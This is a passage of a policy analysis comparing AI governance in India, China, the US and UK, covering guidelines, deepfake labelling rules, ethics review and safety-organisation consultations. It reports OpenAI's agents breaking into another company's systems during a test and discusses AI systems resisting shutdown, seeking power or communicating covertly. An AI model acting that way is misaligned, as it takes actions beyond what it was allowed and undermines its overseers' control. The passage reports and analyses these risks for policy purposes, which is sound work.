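India's Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA), Ajay Kumar Sood, helped start the country's national AI guidelines, and the final text proposed that the PSA chair a new body to coordinate AI policy across government. When the government created that body in April 2026, it made the information technology minister the chair instead. The minister's department also wrote India's binding rules on AI-generated images and video, and is responsible for the country's AI safety institute, which the government had still not formally constituted in October 2026.

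### Who wrote the guidelines

The office of the Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA) advises the government on science and technology and cannot make rules for companies. In 2023 the government set up an advisory group on AI with the PSA as chair. A subcommittee then drafted a report on AI governance. Its members included Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras; Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, a government policy body; and Sharad Sharma, a co-founder of the software think tank iSPIRT. The draft came out for public comment on 6 January 2025, according to ICAI, the Indian accountants' institute, and drew more than 2,500 submissions.

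In July 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) appointed a committee to review the comments and write the final text. Ravindran chaired it, and Ghosh and Sharma were members. Five of its 11 members came from the ministry or its IndiaAI Mission, a programme that funds computing power, data and research. None came from the PSA's office. MeitY issued the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) on 5 November. Sood wrote the preface and unveiled the document, as the government's Press Information Bureau (2025) reported.

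The final text is a "significantly changed revision" of the draft, according to LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025). One clear addition is a set of seven principles that the committee adapted from an August 2025 report for India's central bank. They include "Innovation over Restraint", meaning that responsible innovation should take priority over caution, other things being equal. This fitted the committee's instructions to promote AI adoption and the competitiveness of Indian firms while reducing the risks.

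### Six kinds of risk

The committee sorted the risks into six categories:

- malicious uses, such as deepfakes and attacks on AI models;
- bias and discrimination;
- failures of transparency, such as using personal data to build a system without consent;
- systemic risks, such as disruption when a few companies dominate the market;
- loss of control;
- threats to national security.

A ten-point overview near the front lists the other five categories but omits loss of control, so a busy official could easily miss it. In the main text, the committee warns that advanced AI systems might communicate through covert protocols or work together in ways that make security problems worse. It recommends that people review AI decisions at critical points. Some systems, such as those that trade shares, act too fast for this, so the committee suggests automatic limits and circuit breakers. A circuit breaker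 works best against a fault that its designers anticipated, such as a sudden fall in share prices. The committee also recommends regular tests and audit trails in critical sectors.

The committee also wanted India to assess risks from empirical evidence of harm. A national database would collect reports of AI incidents, and organisations could report their own failures without fear of penalties. This approach should work well for common harms such as fraud, but it could underestimate the risk of loss of control, because a rare, severe failure may leave few records before it happens. The committee did recommend simulation exercises and scenario planning, much like the work of Britain's GO-Science, but its action plan lists scenario planning as a long-term task.

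### Relying on existing law

The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". Someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake may already be breaking the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the criminal code of 2023. A company that trains a model on personal data without consent may be breaking the data protection act.

Existing law has gaps, however. Indian law bans the use of prenatal tests to select a child's sex, but the committee feared that people could get round the ban by misusing AI tools that read medical scans. The Information Technology Act protects intermediaries, such as social media companies, from liability for what other people post, if they do not alter it. An AI system that generates the material itself probably falls outside that protection. The committee recommended clarifying the act and making liability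 depend on a company's role, the care it took and the level of risk.

The case for relying on existing law is weakest for loss of control. The committee's table of AI harms and applicable laws has seven entries, including market manipulation and discrimination in hiring, but none concerns a system that escapes its operators' control.

### The white paper on "techno-legal" governance

The PSA's office released a white paper on its approach, *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework*, on 23 January 2026, according to IANS's *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance*. "Techno-legal" means building legal requirements into the design of an AI system, so that software carries them out or checks them automatically. According to Independent Directors Databank (2026), the office argued that traditional laws could not keep up with systems that change, spread quickly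 and cross borders. It proposed no standalone AI law, according to Bansal (2026), in *Why India's Latest AI Governance White Paper Rejects a Standalone AI Law*.

AMLEGALS's *Top 14 Insights from "Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance"* lists four foundations of the approach: standard automated checks, audit trails, low-cost compliance through public digital infrastructure, and readiness for future technology. The controls apply at five stages of an AI system's life, beginning with data collection.

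India's Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) already uses consent tokens, which are digital records of permission, to control the sharing of personal data in finance. A version for AI training would protect privacy when data enters a model and make the use of that data easier to audit. The 2025 guidelines note that privacy techniques can reduce a model's performance and that DEPA offers little control over what the model does once it is trained.

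Techno-legal rules work best when a computer can answer the legal question. Software can check whether a person has given consent or a file carries a particular mark. It is much less reliable at deciding whether a video is defamatory or a loan decision was fair. People would still have to make those judgements, and courts would have to settle disputes.

The white paper also called Indian governance fragmented, reactive and open to misuse, according to DT Next's *Flagging governance risks*. The office expected AI to keep spreading faster than safeguards until the new controls were working on a large scale.

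### Following a mark on a synthetic video

Suppose someone uses an AI app to make a video in which an election official falsely announces that voting has moved to another day. The app can mark the video with a visible label, provenance metadata (a record of where the file came from and which tools changed it), or a watermark (a pattern in the image or sound that people do not notice but software can detect). *Deepfake Defences 2* (2025), from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, examines all three methods.

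The Indian committee cited C2PA, a widely used standard for provenance metadata. The app adds a cryptographic signature and a digital fingerprint of the video to the record. When someone uploads the file, the platform can check that the signature is valid and that the fingerprint still matches. If both checks succeed, the platform can tell viewers that AI made the video. Checking a watermark instead requires a detector designed to recognise its pattern.

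The marks are easy to lose. A messaging service may discard the metadata when it compresses the video, and a screen recording is a new file without it. Cropping can remove the visible label. A watermark may survive compression but not heavier editing, and a forger can avoid it by using an open-weight model and switching off the code that adds it. The committee acknowledged that malicious actors could bypass such safeguards and that tracing content could threaten people's privacy.

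Even an intact mark does not show whether content is deceptive. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* explains that C2PA can indicate that certain AI tools made or altered an image, but is not designed to check facts or look for signs of a deepfake. A harmless satirical video may carry a mark that a forgery lacks. Someone could also run an embarrassing but genuine video through an AI tool to give it a mark, then dismiss it as fake.

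The committee's proposed standards for certifying information as genuine would avoid some of these problems. If the election authority signed all its own videos, voters and journalists could check whether an announcement was real without cooperation from the forger. Signing would help less with footage from a bystander's phone, because the owner may have good reason to remain anonymous.

### The labelling rules of February 2026

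The IT ministry made some of these marks a legal requirement. It amended its internet rules under the Information Technology Act on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect on 20 February, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content* (2026). LexisNexis reports that the amendments cover AI-made or altered content that appears real, except for routine editing, accessibility improvements, and good-faith educational or design work.

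Platforms must label synthetic content prominently. They must also embed metadata and unique identifiers that nobody can remove, according to Outlook Money's *India's IT Amendment Rules 2026*. In the election example, the app would have to mark the video and the platform would have to keep the mark visible. If a court or the government ordered the platform to remove the video, it would have three hours to comply instead of 36. The person who made the video could separately face impersonation charges.

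The requirement for permanent metadata is hard to meet because anyone can strip metadata from a file outside the platform's control. A platform can preserve the marks it receives but cannot restore those removed before upload, so honest users are the most likely to comply. Under the rules, platforms are also expected to look for unlawful synthetic content themselves, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. For unmarked videos, platforms must rely on detection software that will miss some forgeries and flag some genuine recordings.

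The three-hour limit is the greater worry for free speech. It leaves a platform little time to check whether an order is lawful or a video is satire. Delay can expose the company to legal action, while removing a lawful post usually does it little harm, so it has good reason to comply without checking. According to DW, authorities can order removals under any Indian law, including laws on national security and public order. The shorter limits apply to all content, according to LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026), so a platform could remove a genuine video of police misconduct as quickly as a deepfake.

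The case for speed is reasonable, because false announcements about voting and sexual images shared without consent can do most of their damage within 36 hours. The ministry could have kept the three-hour limit for a short list of such emergencies and allowed more time for review in other cases.

The ministry also moved faster than the guidelines had proposed. They called for experts to develop and rigorously test standards for authenticating content, and for the new coordinating body to review the law on deepfakes. But the ministry released its draft rules for consultation in October 2025, according to DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026), and the final rules took effect two months before the coordinating body existed. The hurry is understandable because the committee had called for immediate action on deepfakes, but platforms had to add permanent marks before India had tested which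 marks would last.

### Who is in charge, and what exists so far

The science adviser's influence was greatest at the start, as the table shows.

| Document or body | Science adviser's part | IT ministry's part |
|---|---|---|
| Draft guidelines, January 2025 | Chaired the advisory group behind them | Published them for comment |
| Final guidelines, November 2025 | Wrote the preface and unveiled them | Appointed the drafters and issued the text |
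| Techno-legal white paper, January 2026 | His office released it | None reported |
| Labelling rules, February 2026 | None reported | Wrote and issued them |
| Coordinating body, April 2026 | Member | The minister chairs it |
| AI safety institute | None reported | Responsible for setting it up |

In January 2026, the PSA's white paper still described the PSA as the future chair of the coordinating body, according to The Tribune's *India unveils techno-legal AI governance framework to balance innovation and risk*. Three months later, the government created the AI Governance and Economic Group under the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. The PSA is one of several senior officials in the group, according to Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight*. The IT ministry's top civil servant heads the expert committee that advises the group.

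A minister can change rules and press other departments to act, whereas a science adviser has to persuade them. But Vaishnaw's ministry promotes AI, which gives it a reason to play down risks that might slow adoption. Sood would not have been judging his own department's programmes, but he might not have been much more cautious, since his preface to the guidelines calls AI a "force multiplier" for national development.

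The group's work is broader than originally proposed. It has to assess AI's effects on jobs and sort AI uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", according to Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body to Steer National Strategy* (2026). The sorting depends on the available data and skills, the legal framework, and how well workers could adjust. Safety test results are not among the listed criteria, although the group is also supposed to study emerging risks.

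India would need a working safety institute to supply such results. The ministry announced one in January 2025, and that November the guidelines described it as "recently established" and assigned it to test AI systems, draft standards and advise the government. But the ministry did not advertise for a director until May 2026, according to *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times. The article adds that no Indian body works solely on testing the models on sale to Indian users.

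Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, said in October 2026 that its "Safe and Trusted AI" programme had 13 projects in place and that more would follow once the government formally constituted the institute. At the same event, Mayank Vatsa of IIT Jodhpur complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark" (Ayush, 2026, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*). Without Indian tests, officials may not learn whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Hindi or Tamil.

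Lack of money does not obviously explain the delay. The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about 104 billion rupees over five years, according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*, but this also covers computing power, data and support for start-ups, so the total is a poor guide to spending on safety. The ministry has made more progress with data sharing. On 31 October 2026 it launched a handbook on using DEPA for AI training, as Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026) reports.

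The government may also be moving away from relying on existing law. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). It is supposed to cover safety, cybersecurity, deepfakes and algorithmic harm. The day before, Shrivastava had cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, as evidence that AI needs proper regulation. The guidelines rejected a separate law based on how the risks looked in 2025, so new evidence is a good reason to reconsider. But if the ministry writes rules for the most capable models before its institute is working, it will have to rely on foreign institutes and the developers to learn what those models can do.

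## China: ethics review of AI research and the science ministry

China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) helps write binding rules, which the science offices in the other four countries cannot do. Since December 2023, organisations have had to submit ethically risky research, including AI research, to an ethics committee, and some projects also need approval from outside experts. But the industry ministry took the lead on AI ethics in April 2026, and the internet regulator guides the country's main framework on AI risk. The ethics rules let committees stop a dangerous project, although most of these committees belong to the organisations whose work they review.

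### From principles to rules

MOST began with advice. In 2019 an expert committee it had set up, led by the policy scholar Xue Lan, published principles for responsible AI, including that AI should be safe and controllable. The committee's 2021 ethical norms added that people should be able to leave an interaction with an AI system, or halt the system, at any time. Neither document was law, but *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), the Chongqing Science and Technology Bureau's guide to ethics review, cites the norms as one of its grounds, alongside national legislation.

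Ethics review came from medicine. The lawyers Gu, You and colleagues (2023) explain in *企业或需自设伦理委员会* that Chinese regulators widened their attention from the life sciences to other research as AI and gene editing advanced. The policies they issued from 2019 onwards were mostly too general for an organisation to apply. One was a set of opinions that the central offices of the Communist Party and the government issued in March 2022. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) had released the draft in July 2021, according to a translator's note in *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

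In March 2023 China's leaders reorganised the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). They put it under a new Party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, and moved some of its work to other ministries, including the industry ministry. MOST still led the drafting of detailed ethics review rules, which it issued that autumn with nine other bodies, including the military's science and technology committee. The covering notice to MOST's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023) records that the commission had approved the rules. MOST could therefore write rules for universities and companies, but only with the commission's agreement.

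### Who needs an ethics committee

The rules cover universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies. Under the rules, which CSET translated in full as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), an organisation must set up an ethics review committee if it works in a field such as medicine or AI and its research involves "sensitive" ethical areas. The rules do not define "sensitive", so an AI company has some room to decide that it does not need a committee. Without one, it would still have to send any project that needs review to another organisation's committee.

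A project needs review if it involves human participants, personal data or laboratory animals, or if it could create ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. The second condition is broad enough to include much AI research.

A committee has at least seven members, including specialists in the field, experts in ethics and law, and people from other organisations. Members serve for up to five years and can be reappointed. The host organisation has to provide staff, offices and money, and ensure that the committee works independently. These duties are hard to reconcile when the project under review is a company's most important product. The outside members may find it easier to object, but the rules do not set a minimum number.

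### An ambulance system under review

Suppose a private company in Chengdu is developing an AI system that chooses which ambulance to send to each emergency call without waiting for a human dispatcher. Under the 2023 rules, the project's leader first assesses its ethical risks and then applies to the company's ethics committee. The application sets out the research plan, the sources of funding and data, any conflicts of interest, and how the company will handle emergencies during the research.

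At least five committee members meet to discuss the project. They must judge whether its benefits justify its risks, whether the company handles its data lawfully, and whether the algorithm is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. They might find that the system sends help more slowly to districts with poor records of past calls. The committee can approve the project, approve it with changes, ask to see it again after changes, or refuse it. Approval needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present, so four if five attend. The committee normally has 30 days to decide.

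Suppose the company's committee approves the project on condition that a dispatcher can override the system. The company cannot start yet, because highly autonomous systems that affect people's safety are on a national list of work that needs a second review. The company applies to the provincial authority, which appoints a panel of at least five experts. Members of the company's committee cannot take part. The panel checks whether the committee followed the rules and assessed the risks reasonably, and two-thirds of all panel members must agree. The panel must also consider "the actual situation of China's S&T development", so a project's value to national technology can affect an ethical decision.

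The provincial authority normally replies within 30 days. The company's committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion, and the company registers the project on a national platform. After that, the committee checks the project about every six months, compared with every 12 months for ordinary work, and can suspend or end it if it has become too risky. If the company later wanted the system to control traffic lights too, both reviews would probably have to start again.

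The process has faster routes. Two members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, but if they disagree on anything, it goes to a full meeting. In a public emergency, the whole process, including the second review, should take no more than 72 hours.

The second review provides most of the independence, but the company's own committee decides whether a project is on the national list. If the committee classifies the ambulance system as a tool that only advises dispatchers, the provincial experts may never review it. Anyone can report a suspected violation to the authorities, but outsiders would need to know the project exists.

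### What is on the list

The 2023 list has seven categories. Four concern biology and medicine, such as research that alters human embryos and clinical studies of brain implants. The other three can involve AI:

- systems that join people and computers and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social awareness;
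- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

The category on public opinion depends on what a system can do, not on whether its statements are true or its developer intends to manipulate anyone. In the British experiments, ordinary chatbots changed people's political opinions, so a strict official could apply this category to almost any popular chatbot. The category could also cover researchers who train a more persuasive model to study the danger.

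The category on autonomy depends on where people will use a system. It clearly covers ambulances but fits general-purpose AI less well, because a developer may train a model before anyone has decided what to use it for. An agent that writes software may pose a safety risk that isn't obvious from its purpose. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into another company's systems during a test. The list also leaves out models that could help people build weapons. Projects involving such models may still need an ordinary review, but outside experts would not have to check the result.

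### The industry ministry takes over AI

In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other bodies, including MOST, issued separate rules for AI. The rules kept most of the 2023 procedure and the three AI categories. *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, published by SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards, lists the bodies responsible. The military committee and two national academies that were included in 2023 are no longer on the list, while the economic planning agency, the central bank and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), have been added.

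The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) still coordinates science ethics overall, but the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is now responsible for AI and for interpreting the new rules, according to an unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The two ministries and other departments will jointly revise the list of AI projects. Like India's IT ministry, MIIT also promotes the AI industry, so it has a reason to keep reviews quick and cheap.

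The new rules are more specific about control. Reviewers must ask whether users can guide a system and intervene in its operation, whether it can cope with extreme situations, and whether investigators can use its logs to trace what went wrong. The ambulance company would therefore find it much harder to leave out an override for dispatchers.

Local authorities can also set up service centres that review projects for other organisations. This helps small companies that cannot find seven suitable committee members. A centre can carry out the first or the second review of a project, but not both.

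One exemption could greatly reduce the number of second reviews by outside experts. Companies already have to register or file many recommendation algorithms, deepfake tools and generative AI services with the authorities. If the officials handling a filing also check ethical requirements, the project may not need a second review. MIIT's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), an official explanation of the rules, presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The exemption avoids duplicate work, but it replaces a panel of specialists with an administrative check, often by the internet regulator. Systems that can sway public opinion are the most likely to qualify, since many of them are public services that companies already have to register or file.

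### Signs of enforcement

Under the 2023 rules, officials can act against anyone who forges documents, starts a listed project without both approvals or goes beyond what a committee approved. The rules set no fines and leave penalties to other laws. The 2026 rules do the same, naming the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. Organisations first investigate violations by their own staff, but a higher authority takes over if the organisation or its managers are under suspicion.

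Public evidence shows that officials are putting the system in place. ISTIC's *国家科技伦理管理信息登记平台建设项目用户操作手册* (2023), a user manual for the national registration platform, appeared just before the first rules took effect. In May 2026 MIIT announced a trial of AI ethics review in provinces with national zones for AI innovation, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The provinces are to refine their rules, help organisations set up committees and look into creating service centres. This work was still necessary more than two years after the first rules took effect, which suggests that many organisations had not fully applied them.

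None of this shows that ethics review has stopped a dangerous AI project. Neither MIIT's explanation nor Xinhua's report on the trial mentions a refused project or a punished company. Committees may have changed or refused projects in private, as they do in other countries. Organisations must already report to the national platform on their committee's work every March, so the government could publish yearly totals of projects approved, changed and refused without revealing trade secrets.

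### The AI Safety Governance Framework

MOST plays a smaller part in China's main account of AI risk, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a committee that writes cybersecurity standards, published the first version in 2024 and has updated it every September since, under CAC's guidance. Version 2.0 covered nearly 30 risks and paired them with technical countermeasures. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out that the framework is not binding, but that China tends to turn such guidance into standards and rules quickly. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks.

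In that version, TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out AI systems that acquire outside resources, copy themselves and seek power, "creating risks of vying with humanity for control", as Jiang (2025) reports in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*. Its countermeasures against loss of control included circuit breakers and a single control for stopping a system in an extreme situation. TC260 also warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to remove such material from training data. It gave much less advice on open models. It recognised that criminals could train malicious versions, but recommended little beyond more assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another.

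TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* came out on 14 September 2026. In the preface, the committee observes that AI is beginning to improve itself and asks whether the speed and direction of its development could escape human control. The framework still makes promoting innovation the first priority. A new appendix covers AI agents. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, each agent should have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and a person should approve its high-risk actions. When an organisation retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and shut down anything still running. The commentary compares this to how a company manages its staff.

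Stronger rules for agents may follow. In a May 2026 policy, CAC, the economic planning agency and MIIT told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. China has also started to draft a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. The standard could cover agents that ethics review misses, because it would apply to a product whether or not a committee had considered its development risky.

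| Document | Who leads | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| AI principles (2019) and ethical norms (2021) | Expert committee set up by MOST | Voluntary |
| Rules on ethics review of all research (2023) | MOST | Binding |
| Rules on ethics review of AI (2026) | MIIT, with MOST coordinating research ethics overall | Binding |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024 to 2026) | TC260, under CAC's guidance | Voluntary, but a basis for standards |

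### Restraining research or controlling information

Officials argue that ethics review prevents harm before a product reaches the public. MIIT mentions algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes as growing problems and describes review as a way to protect a safety "bottom line". The procedure gives this view some support, since a committee reviews a project before it starts, can demand a way for people to intervene, and can stop the work later. Few countries require anything similar for AI research that involves no human participants. A company that has to write down how its system might fail may also find problems it would otherwise have missed.

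Critics can point to the category on public opinion. In a country where the Communist Party decides which opinions are acceptable, a rule about systems that guide "social awareness" could easily protect the Party rather than the public. In its introduction to a draft of the AI rules, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, the research centre CSET says the committees' job is to confirm that a technology neither endangers lives nor undermines "the Communist Party-led social order". Sheehan and Singer consider control over politically sensitive content the main motive for China's binding AI rules up to 2025, and privacy, discrimination and jobs lesser ones. The latest framework lists threats to the state's ideology alongside loss of control.

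But Sheehan and Singer were writing about AI regulation in general, and their description fits ethics review less well. Only one of the seven categories in the 2023 list concerns public opinion, and most of the others come from biology and medicine. The government also has more direct ways to control what chatbots tell people, including the filings that can now replace the second review. If censorship were the main purpose of ethics review, it would be odd to exempt the systems most relevant to censorship from review by outside experts.

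The same review can serve both purposes. A committee that examines a highly persuasive chatbot might prevent a fraudster from using it to manipulate pensioners, or it might make sure that the chatbot never criticises the government. The rules do not show which happens more often, but published decisions would, particularly if they showed whether committees ask for changes because a system is hard to control or because of the opinions it might spread.

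### Concordia AI and the state laboratories

Foreign governments often have to judge Chinese policy on AI safety from official documents. Concordia AI, a long-term safety organisation, is one of the few groups that work with people both in China and abroad. At the AI summit in Seoul, its founder, Brian Tse, introduced it as a "Beijing-based social enterprise" and called for international agreement on red lines, meaning risks that no country should accept. Concordia AI now also has a base in Singapore.

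Much of Concordia AI's contact with officials and state-backed laboratories happens around the World AI Conference, a large annual event in Shanghai. In July 2024 it hosted a forum there on the safety of advanced AI. The speakers included the directors of two such laboratories, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Gao Wen of Peng Cheng Laboratory, and Yoshua Bengio also took part. Bengio and Zhou returned for the 2026 forum, joined by Xue Lan, who had led the work on the 2019 principles. These meetings let Chinese researchers with official connections discuss severe risks with foreign scientists without either side having to negotiate for a government.

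The closest cooperation has been with Shanghai AI Laboratory. In 2025 the two organisations published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI. It sets red lines for dangers that a developer should not accept, and yellow lines as earlier warnings. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes how the laboratory then used the framework to test models. For each risk, its researchers considered where people would use a model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. They examined seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, strategic deception and AI research without human control.

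This approach starts with what a model can do, so it covers several dangers missing from the ethics list. The laboratory published an updated assessment in February 2026 in a new version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). However, the framework does not bind other developers, and a laboratory that both builds and tests models has an interest in the results.

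Concordia AI also runs its own tests, and in May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it announced that its risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed an important threshold. When China added AI to its Cybersecurity Law, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* concluded that the change created no new binding duties for developers. The 2026 ethics rules rely on that law for some of their penalties.

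Concordia's influence on policy is harder to judge. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed China's top leaders on AI in April 2025, warned at that year's Shanghai conference about AI that improves itself. The official framework included the same warning a year later, but it could have come from Zheng, foreign companies' reports or many other people. Shanghai AI Laboratory offers a more direct route to policymakers, since one of its researchers, Wang Yingchun, wrote a commentary for CAC's website on version 2.0 of the framework. He said the framework's aims included the long-term survival of humanity, a subject that Concordia and the laboratory had already been working on together.

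## Working with organisations that study long-term AI risk

Science offices in the United States and Britain have taken advice from long-term AI safety organisations. They have invited written submissions, consulted these organisations' staff about reports and used outside measurements of what AI can do. A Chinese state laboratory has similarly worked with Concordia AI. The public record usually shows who took part but seldom whose advice made a difference, so it is hard to judge whether such organisations have too much influence.

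### A submission to the White House in 2016

In June 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which asked the public to help identify challenges and recommend directions for research. Anyone could reply in up to 2,000 words. OSTP did not pay for replies and warned that it might post them online unchanged. The White House (2016) released all 161 on 6 September, five weeks before the National Science and Technology Council published its report on the future of AI. The collection, OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), opens with a software company's views on running cities, so safety organisations were competing for attention with people interested in very different subjects.

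In its reply, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) said it feared that machines would pursue their programmed goals too well when those goals left out something people care about. It did not expect machines to become conscious and rebel. MIRI quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who points out that a system will often push anything missing from its goal to an extreme. For example, suppose a company tells a scheduling system to deliver parcels as quickly and cheaply as possible. If the goal doesn't include the drivers' rest, the system may eliminate it, because longer shifts make deliveries faster and cheaper.

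MIRI asked for research in three areas. Value specification means giving a system goals that capture what its operators want, perhaps by having it learn from their behaviour. High reliability means making sure it pursues those goals dependably. Error tolerance means limiting the damage if the designers make a mistake. One example is a system that people can shut down and that has no incentive to cause or prevent the shutdown. This is harder than adding a switch, because a system that loses reward when turned off has a reason to resist, while one given too much reward to make up for the loss has a reason to get itself turned off.

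MIRI also wanted more basic theory, such as how a machine should reason about mathematical facts it has not had time to work out. It compared this work to probability theory, which mathematicians developed long before anyone used it to analyse machine learning. On policy, it warned that developers would cut corners on safety if they raced each other. It suggested incentives for them to cooperate but advised against broad regulation, because experts were so uncertain about AI's future and the technology could do so much good.

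The results included much of what MIRI wanted. The National Science and Technology Council recommended research on longer-term capabilities, but concluded that fears about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. According to MIRI, the council also discussed the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which MIRI had recommended, and cited MIRI's own paper on the lessons of famous AI predictions. According to IAPP's *White House releases strategic plan for AI research and development*, the accompanying research plan made the safety and security of AI systems one of its seven strategies. The council wanted officials considering regulation to ask first whether existing rules already covered a risk.

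But many others had given similar advice. Google and its research company X both recommended "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Google researchers had helped write. Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, proposed four topics that were ready for funding, including how to stop an algorithm from resisting interruption. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering, though it said most researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence. The council would probably have recommended safety research even if MIRI had sent nothing. MIRI's more unusual requests, such as funding for basic theory, would better test its influence, but the council's conclusion on general AI is too broad to show whether it accepted them.

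The exercise also left misunderstandings uncorrected. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business association, told OSTP that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient. MIRI had rejected that idea in its own submission. There was only one round of written comments, so neither could answer the other, and an official who read only the Chamber's reply would have misunderstood what MIRI feared. The disagreement between MIRI and AAAI was more useful. AAAI thought losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous system, so researchers could learn from existing safety engineering. Andrew Critch, a MIRI researcher who sent a separate reply, thought much more powerful systems would find clever ways around their constraints, as human hackers do, so engineers would have to search for failures they had not yet seen.

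A consultation can also give an organisation official language to quote later. In the 2016 research plan, the government had described value alignment, or making AI systems act in line with human values, as an open research problem. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, or GCRI (2022), quoted that statement to OSTP in March 2022 and agreed that the research was important. Despite its interest in catastrophes, GCRI also raised a present harm, websites whose algorithms promote extremist content to hold people's attention. The government updated its research plan the following year, but it would have received similar advice from others too.

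### The experts behind two British reports

Britain's GO-Science has consulted safety organisations more directly. For the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, its staff spoke to more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. The acknowledgements name 50 individuals. Five worked for organisations concerned with AI safety or long-term risk:

- Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge;
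- Haydn Belfield, of the same centre and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also at Cambridge;
- Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who also led work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI);
- Charlotte Stix, of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour;
- Connor Leahy, of Conjecture, an AI safety company.

Fourteen of the 50 worked for companies that develop AI, including seven at Google DeepMind. Most of the others came from universities, research institutes and public bodies.

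In 2026, the Government Office for Science named 16 outside experts who had reviewed or advised on its updated scenarios. Two worked for companies that develop AI, Google DeepMind and IBM. Four came from organisations that study long-term risk: Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Sam Manning of GovAI, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Jose Hernandez-Orallo of the Leverhulme Centre. These organisations' share of the named experts rose from a tenth to a quarter, while the companies' share fell from 28 per cent to about 13 per cent.

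GO-Science's warning about existential harm was also stronger in 2026 than in 2023. The new reviewers could have caused the change, but AI had also become much more capable in the meantime, and AISI had joined the project team. The two lists also cover different work, since the 2023 list includes people who only attended workshops, whereas the 2026 list covers reviewers and advisers.

GO-Science does not record what any of these experts recommended. It does list some changes made after peer review, such as moving limits on computing power and data into its assessment of capability, so readers can see what changed in 2026 but not who asked for it. MIRI's requests to the 2016 consultation are public, but readers cannot tell which of them the council acted on. An office could solve both problems by publishing reviewers' main comments, anonymised if necessary, with its replies.

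Better descriptions of the reviewers would also help. The 2023 list gave both of Korinek's posts, so readers could see his connection with GovAI, but the 2026 list gave only his university. He may have left GovAI by then, and a short statement of recent paid roles would have made that clear. Five people appear in both lists, including Hobbs, who was a consultant to the OECD in 2023. The 2026 report cites a paper he led for the OECD on AI's possible paths to 2030. Offices can reasonably return to people who know the subject, and reviewers often write work worth citing. But a small group that keeps reviewing the same project may become less likely to question its assumptions.

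### Using METR's measurements

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) influenced the 2026 scenarios, though it was not listed among the reviewers. GO-Science used METR's figures on the length of software tasks that AI can complete about half the time as evidence that AI had become far more capable since the first scenarios. It also listed these figures among many sources for its view of future progress.

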